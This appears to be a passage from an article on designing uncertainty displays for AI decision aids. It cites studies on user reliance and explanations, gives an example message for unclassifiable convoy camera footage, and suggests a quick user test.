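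Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, found that a moderate amount of uncertainty information best supported appropriate reliance. Doubt about good advice can lead users to reject it needlessly, as the pharmacists did, so a system should interrupt only when the uncertainty could change the action and the user has time to respond. It can show smaller uncertainties on a page that the user opens when needed.

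Users like being told why a forecast is uncertain, but the benefits are less clear. Nine of the 16 hospital staff wanted explanations of the forecasts. In a separate task, Rollwagen and colleagues added short reasons to the AI's suggested shift changes and tracked participants' eye movements. With reasons, participants looked more at the suggestions and less at the schedule, but they accepted almost the same number of suggestions (4.50 out of 6, compared with 4.44 without reasons). Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that participants took the reasons as reassurance instead of checking the suggestions. Explaining why a forecast is uncertain could have the same effect unless the explanation prompts people to check the evidence.

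That is a good argument for including a next step. For the convoy's unreadable footage, a message could read: "The camera can't classify this scene. It looks unlike the training footage. Have someone watch the clip before you choose a route." This gives the commander the reason for the doubt and a next step, and leaves out the uncertainty mass of 1. The advice is based on what participants asked for, and Rollwagen and colleagues have not yet tested a display that follows it.

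A builder can run a first test in an afternoon by asking a dozen intended users which forecast is least certain and what they would do about it. Those questions were enough to expose the problem with the shaded bands. The test should include some cases where the system is confidently wrong and many where it is right, because a display that helps in the first kind of case can do harm in the second.
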